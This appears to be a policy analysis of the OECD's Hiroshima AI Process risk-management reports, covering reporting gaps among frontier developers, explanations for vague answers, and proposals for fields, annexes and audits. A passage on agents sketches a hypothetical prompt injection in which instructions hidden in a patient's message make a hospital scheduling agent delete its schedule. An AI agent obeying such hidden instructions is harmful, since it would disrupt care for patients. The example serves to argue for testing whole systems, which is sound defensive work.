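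Even the fuller documents seldom estimate how many people would attempt an attack, or how much added risk the company would accept. The invented hospital calculation depended on both numbers. Anthropic is known to make rough estimates of expected damage that it doesn't publish, which explains part of the gap in its case. These documents don't show whether the other companies make such estimates.

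### The starting point for question 1A

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all mentioned thresholds or risk levels in their 2025 reports, though no question asked for them directly. They could reuse that material to answer much of question 1A in version 2.0, which covers thresholds for severe risks. A better answer would include an example specific enough to test, with an attacker and a baseline.

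The point to check in the October 2026 reports differs by company. OpenAI's report covers the third quarter of 2026, when the company declared Astra Critical, so it had a real case to use as an example. Anthropic had to choose between its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no cyber threshold, and its compliance framework, which covers cyber. Its choice would indicate whether it regards a cyberattack as a potentially intolerable risk or mainly as a legal matter. If the unnamed American organisation is Google, the point to check is whether its report mentions biological weapons. Microsoft would need to explain what baseline it uses to judge whether uplift is "significant".

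Any such comparison has to allow for changes to the reporting form. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes in a guide for new participants that some questions and the format of the answers differ between the two versions. A company might now tick a box where it once wrote several paragraphs about its red-teaming, even if its testers do the same work. Question 1A is the best place to look for changes in practice because it calls for a written explanation, though a company could still answer it with a link.

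Amazon's only report predates the question, while Cohere's only report, from October 2026, came after it. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so a specific answer to 1A would add more to the public record for Cohere than for any of the others.

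## What the full set of reports shows, and how far it can be relied on

Few of the organisations that answer the OECD's questionnaire are frontier developers. By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations, including a preparatory school, the Paris public transport operator and an online marketplace for freelancers. The reports show which practices organisations are willing to describe in public. They contain little evidence of how well those practices work, and most concern systems that could do little to help someone carry out a severe attack.

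### The first 20 reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025) analyses the first 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations broadly follow the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act when they classify risks. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also points to the influence of EU law, although only three of the 20 organisations were based in the EU.

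The AI Act's best-known categories are based on a system's intended use, such as recruitment or law enforcement. A company that borrows them can therefore classify its products carefully without considering how an attacker might misuse them. The Act's separate rules for the most capable models do cover weapons and cyberattacks, but few of the 20 organisations build such models.

The reporting organizations that build highly capable models described capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Only four of the 20 organizations had signed the Seoul Commitments (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and all four had already published thresholds in their safety frameworks, so this finding adds little to what was already public.

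The OECD also found that larger technology firms tend to concentrate on risks to society and have more advanced evaluation methods. But an organisation's size does not reliably indicate whether it studies severe misuse. Of the 24 organisations that had reported by late November 2025, 18 had at least 250 employees and only five were Seoul signatories. Bogen and colleagues found that telecommunications operators and IT service firms mostly fitted AI into their existing systems for managing business risk, and engaged little with the dangers of frontier models. Smaller developers often wrote in detail about testing but said little about who was in charge.

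The OECD (2025) announced in its press release that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports can't support such a firm statement, because they are the companies' own descriptions and the OECD doesn't check them.

### Who reports under version 2.0

The OECD has begun to publish findings from 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. Nine came from France, which had no reporting organisations in 2025 and hosted the launch of version 2.0 during its G7 presidency. Seven came from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada.

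Sixteen of the 31 organisations had reported before. Nine of the 25 that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again by 19 November 2026, although the OECD encourages annual updates. In May, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new questionnaire, but only about 20 of them had a report on the list by mid-November.

Five of the 31 are Seoul signatories: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and probably Google. An average over all 31 is therefore a poor measure of work on severe misuse. If only those five studied how much their models help attackers, the share doing so would look alarming at 16%, even though the developers with the most reason to do such studies had all done them. The share running red-team exercises would look reassuring at 84% if the other 26 all ran them and those five did not.

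The tick-boxes in version 2.0 make such percentages easy to produce. To be informative about misuse, the percentages would have to be calculated separately for frontier developers. The OECD could do this in its next full analysis, which will draw on reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

### What the reports show about AI agents

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) gives figures on AI agents, a fast-growing source of risk. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, for purposes from customer service to legal research. Twenty of the 26 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks agents bring, and 16 describe how they deal with agents when managing risk across a system's lifecycle.

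Only eight of the 26 reports (31%) describe assessing the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, the data and memory it can access, the systems it connects to, the work it supports and the setting in which it runs. One micro-enterprise checks which tools each AI product can access and what it "could do without human action", so this kind of assessment doesn't require a large safety team.

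Connecting a model to other systems can change what an attacker gets from it. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to manage appointments. Testing the whole system, rather than just what the model can write, could show whether a criminal could make the agent delete the schedule by hiding instructions in a patient's message.

Some of the other 18 organisations may carry out such assessments without describing them, so 31% is a minimum if the reports are accurate. The figure also doesn't show how many organisations study attacks carried out with their models, because a company can limit the "system-level threat modelling" that the OECD mentions to protecting its own agents.

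### The signatories that are missing

Fourteen of the twenty Seoul signatories have never published a report.

| Reporting record to 19 November 2026 | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Both 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, probably Google |
| One year only | Amazon (2025), Cohere (2026) |
| Never, though apparently eligible | IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Mistral AI, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, xAI |
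| Never, and probably ineligible | 01.ai, G42, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

To be eligible, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, or that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. Bogen and colleagues list the United Arab Emirates, home of G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, among 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations can't take part. China also appears to meet none of the conditions.

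The other nine absences are harder to excuse. Meta and Mistral AI helped to shape the questionnaire, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). CAIDP records that IBM belongs to the Partners' Community, a group of organisations that supports the Hiroshima process. Bogen and colleagues note that a task force of 17 organisations advised on the questionnaire, and that fewer than half of them had answered it.

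These absences make the reports show developers as a group in too good a light. When the Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in July 2026, the top three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three have reported to the OECD, at least through a parent company, and none of the other six has. The comparison is slightly circular because Hiroshima reporting is one of the 37 indicators used in the grading. Also, three of the six are Chinese companies that probably couldn't report. But Meta, xAI and Mistral AI apparently could have, and xAI and Mistral AI received failing grades.

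### Two studies of the first round

In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues, most of them at the Brookings Institution or the Center for Democracy and Technology, published the broadest outside study. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped design the questionnaire, practitioners at major companies and members of civil society groups. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey can show what concerns people have but not how common they are. About half the respondents had heard of the questionnaire but didn't know it in detail.

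The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and the page counts in Bogen and colleagues' annex give a median of about 18. Length had little to do with how dangerous an organisation's models might be. For example, Anthropic's report was four pages shorter than that of Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. A third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other material, and about a third referred back to their own earlier answers.

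Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and only one focused on a particular model. This choice matters for misuse because how much a model helps someone cause harm depends on that model and its safeguards. Even if a company describes its general approach accurately, readers may be unable to judge whether its newest model would help a criminal group attack a hospital network.

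Most answers were too general to verify. Organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail, even though they had the means to give more, and directed readers to documents they manage themselves.

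Google, Microsoft and Amazon give unrestricted donations to Brookings, and one of the researchers, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. Some of the study's criticism is aimed at the largest developers, so these ties don't seem to have softened the findings much.

In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on the reports, most of whom had drafted them, at 11 of the first 19 participants. They spent about 30 to 45 minutes with each company. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the others were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviewees spoke anonymously and as individuals, which probably made them franker, although some shared a session with people from other companies.

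Many interviewees found the purpose of some questions unclear. They didn't know how much detail to give, or whether to describe one model or the whole company. Some had mostly rearranged public information, while others had to collect new data. Many said that preparing the report had been useful internally because it made departments coordinate. This may help with risk identification, but the evidence comes from people who had chosen to take part. The researchers couldn't interview eight organisations, including Anthropic, so the study doesn't explain why Anthropic answered mostly by referring readers to its website.

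### Why the answers are so general

The wording of the questions only partly explains this. Microsoft wrote six times as many pages as Anthropic in answer to the same questions, and the open format allowed any company to describe an attacker.

Companies may also withhold details for fear of helping attackers, but that is a poor reason to leave out the type of attacker, the baseline for uplift or the amount of risk the company accepts. Trade secrets could justify withholding test results for an unreleased model. Neither motive explains why Google and Amazon left out details they had already published elsewhere. Confidentiality was also a minority concern in the OECD's 2024 pilot.

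Legal caution is a more plausible explanation for those omissions. Organisations must attest that their answers are true, and a large developer in California can now be fined for breaking its own safety framework. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer to send the OECD a link to one carefully worded document rather than write a second that could contradict it. Bogen and colleagues think regulatory exposure and competition probably shaped the frontier developers' answers, but neither study has direct evidence that lawyers advised companies to say less.

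Many companies may have been writing for other readers. Ema and colleagues identified five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and the company's own staff. A business customer deciding whether to buy a chatbot wants to know about reliability and data handling, and may be put off by a discussion of nerve agents. This probably explains much of the vagueness in reports from firms that sell software to other businesses. The explanation is less convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because officials who read their reports will certainly be interested in weapons.

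The leading developers' longer documents contain substantial parts of a threat model, so a general lack of work doesn't explain the gaps in their reports. But those documents rarely cover how likely attacks are or how much risk is acceptable. On these two questions, the most worrying explanation, that the companies had done little of the work, could still be right. A firm that only uses another company's model to sort invoices can reasonably have done no work on weapons.

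For the frontier developers, the most plausible explanation is that vague questions made it easy to reuse existing material. The questionnaire didn't require a threat model, and a company would have gained little by supplying one, since the OECD lists thin and thorough reports side by side.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
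|---|---|---|
| Broad questions | The same company names attackers and thresholds when a question asks for them | Its answers to specific questions are just as general |
| Fear of helping attackers | Only sensitive steps are missing, mostly for biological weapons | Harmless details, such as the baseline, are missing too |
| Trade secrets | The company publishes the details once a newer model replaces the old one | It withholds them for obsolete models as well |
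| Legal caution | Private filings are much fuller than public ones, and public wording grows vaguer when new penalties take effect | Private and public versions are equally vague |
| Unclear readers | Reports written for officials or researchers contain more on severe misuse | The intended reader makes no difference |
| Little underlying work | An inspector with full access finds no threat model from before the model's release | The inspector finds detailed documents from that time |

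Internal documents would be the most decisive evidence, because they would show whether a company is withholding its analysis or has none. The inspector would need to check their dates, since a company could write a threat model after learning of the inspection. The EU's AI Office can already compare some companies' private filings with their public reports, and it could publish a general finding without revealing any company's secrets.

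Comparing a company's answers from 2025 and 2026 would take much less work, but other things changed along with the questionnaire. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the models became more capable. If OpenAI gave fuller answers in 2026, the reason could be the new question on thresholds, the law or Astra. A researcher could partly separate these causes by looking at questions whose wording hardly changed. If those answers also became fuller, the new wording was probably not the main cause.

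### Standard fields and separate tracks

Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to set minimum expectations for each answer and give examples of good answers. For risk identification, they suggest seven follow-up questions, including how a company ranks its risks, which types of harm it covers, whether its safety teams are independent of its product teams, and who decides in high-risk cases. They also want companies to answer in the form itself, even if that means copying text from elsewhere, and to briefly explain any link they include. In December 2025, G7 ministers also asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

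These changes would help readers compare how companies are run. They would help less with threat modelling, because none of the seven questions covers who might misuse a system or how much it adds to the tools already available. Three short fields would provide much of the missing information: the attacker the company had in mind, the baseline it used, and whether it chose its warning sign before or after the test.

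Adding fields would make reporting more work, and Bogen and colleagues warn that asking for too much detail could discourage smaller companies. Numbers can also be misleading without context. If one company's red-teamers succeed in 2% of attempts and another's in 10%, the first company may have better safeguards or worse red-teamers. A field for the success rate would therefore need a second field for the testers' skills and time.

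Separate tracks for different types of organisation would help with the complaint about workload. Participants in the first round asked for them, and version 2.0 now marks which questions suit model developers, application developers and deployers. Bogen and colleagues also suggest a "HAIP-lite" form for organisations with little capacity, so that the OECD doesn't have to lower its expectations of the others.

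The three roles still don't single out the companies that matter most for severe misuse. "Model developer" covers both OpenAI and a start-up that trains a small speech recogniser. Some companies also hold several roles, and interviewees in the Tokyo study didn't know which one to put first. A frontier track based on the definition in the Seoul Commitments would be more useful. Companies near the boundary would have a reason to deny that they belonged in it, but few people would believe Meta or xAI if they did so.

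### Confidential annexes

Bogen and colleagues propose reports in layers, with a plain summary for general readers and technical annexes for experts. A confidential annex would also let a company share sensitive parts of a threat model with a limited group. The Seoul signatories have already made a similar promise about details they withhold from the public.

An annex would address the fear of helping attackers and most worries about trade secrets. If companies still refused to provide one, those explanations would be much less convincing. The OECD may not be the right recipient, however, because a collection of biological threat models from several leading developers would be a tempting target for spies. A national AI security institute could better protect the material and has staff who could judge it.

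The public would gain little if companies moved every awkward detail into the annex. To prevent this, the public report could state who received the annex, when, and which dangers and parts of a threat model it covers. Readers would then know, for example, that a company had estimated the likelihood of an attack on a hospital network, but not the estimate itself.

### Scores and rankings

Participants have resisted attempts to grade their reports. On 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented criteria and a sample ranking at a meeting of companies, officials and academics in Tokyo, and some attendees objected strongly. They worried that simple scores would ignore differences between industries and cultures and discourage companies from taking part. According to the OECD, participants also argued that ranking could penalise honesty, since a company that admits a weakness might score below one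 that hides it.

Ema and colleagues largely accept the objections. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people start aiming for it. If a score rewarded any mention of red-teaming, every company would mention it. They prefer to give a company credit for openness when it reports.

The argument is sound for scores based only on what companies write about themselves, but treating all reports alike also has a drawback. Bogen and colleagues observe that a company with strong practices gains little reputation from reporting if readers can't tell it apart from the rest, and that companies with weak practices have reason to keep readers from seeing the difference.

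The Future of Life Institute's index suggests that the fear of grades driving companies away may be exaggerated. Its seven reviewers use benchmarks, research papers and other public evidence as well as a company survey. Five of the nine companies returned the survey even though they knew they would be graded publicly, including Meta, which has never reported to the OECD. The institute grades companies whether or not they cooperate, whereas a company that feared a bad score from the OECD could just stop reporting. Grading is therefore better left to outsiders who can include companies that don't take part.

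### Outside checks

Bogen and colleagues ask companies to state which parts of a report an independent party has audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found. Readers could then tell which answers had been checked, and companies could still take part without an audit. Ema and colleagues suggest handling audits through separate schemes to keep the questionnaire voluntary. The two proposals are compatible, since a company could be audited under a separate scheme and report the result to the OECD.

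Vague claims give an auditor little to check. If a company instead writes that it tested its model with 40 experienced intruders against a mock hospital network, the auditor can check the number, the intruders' experience and the results. Standard fields for such details would make audits more useful. But even an accurate report can describe an inadequate threat model, so an auditor should also have the expertise to assess whether the company chose the right attacker.

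On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Three of the developers covered, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have never reported to the OECD.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Letting companies choose their own auditors also creates a conflict of interest, as it does in financial auditing. Outsiders will learn only that an audit took place unless the companies publish a summary of the findings. If they do, and the auditors have access to internal documents, the audits could still provide the missing evidence about threat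 models.
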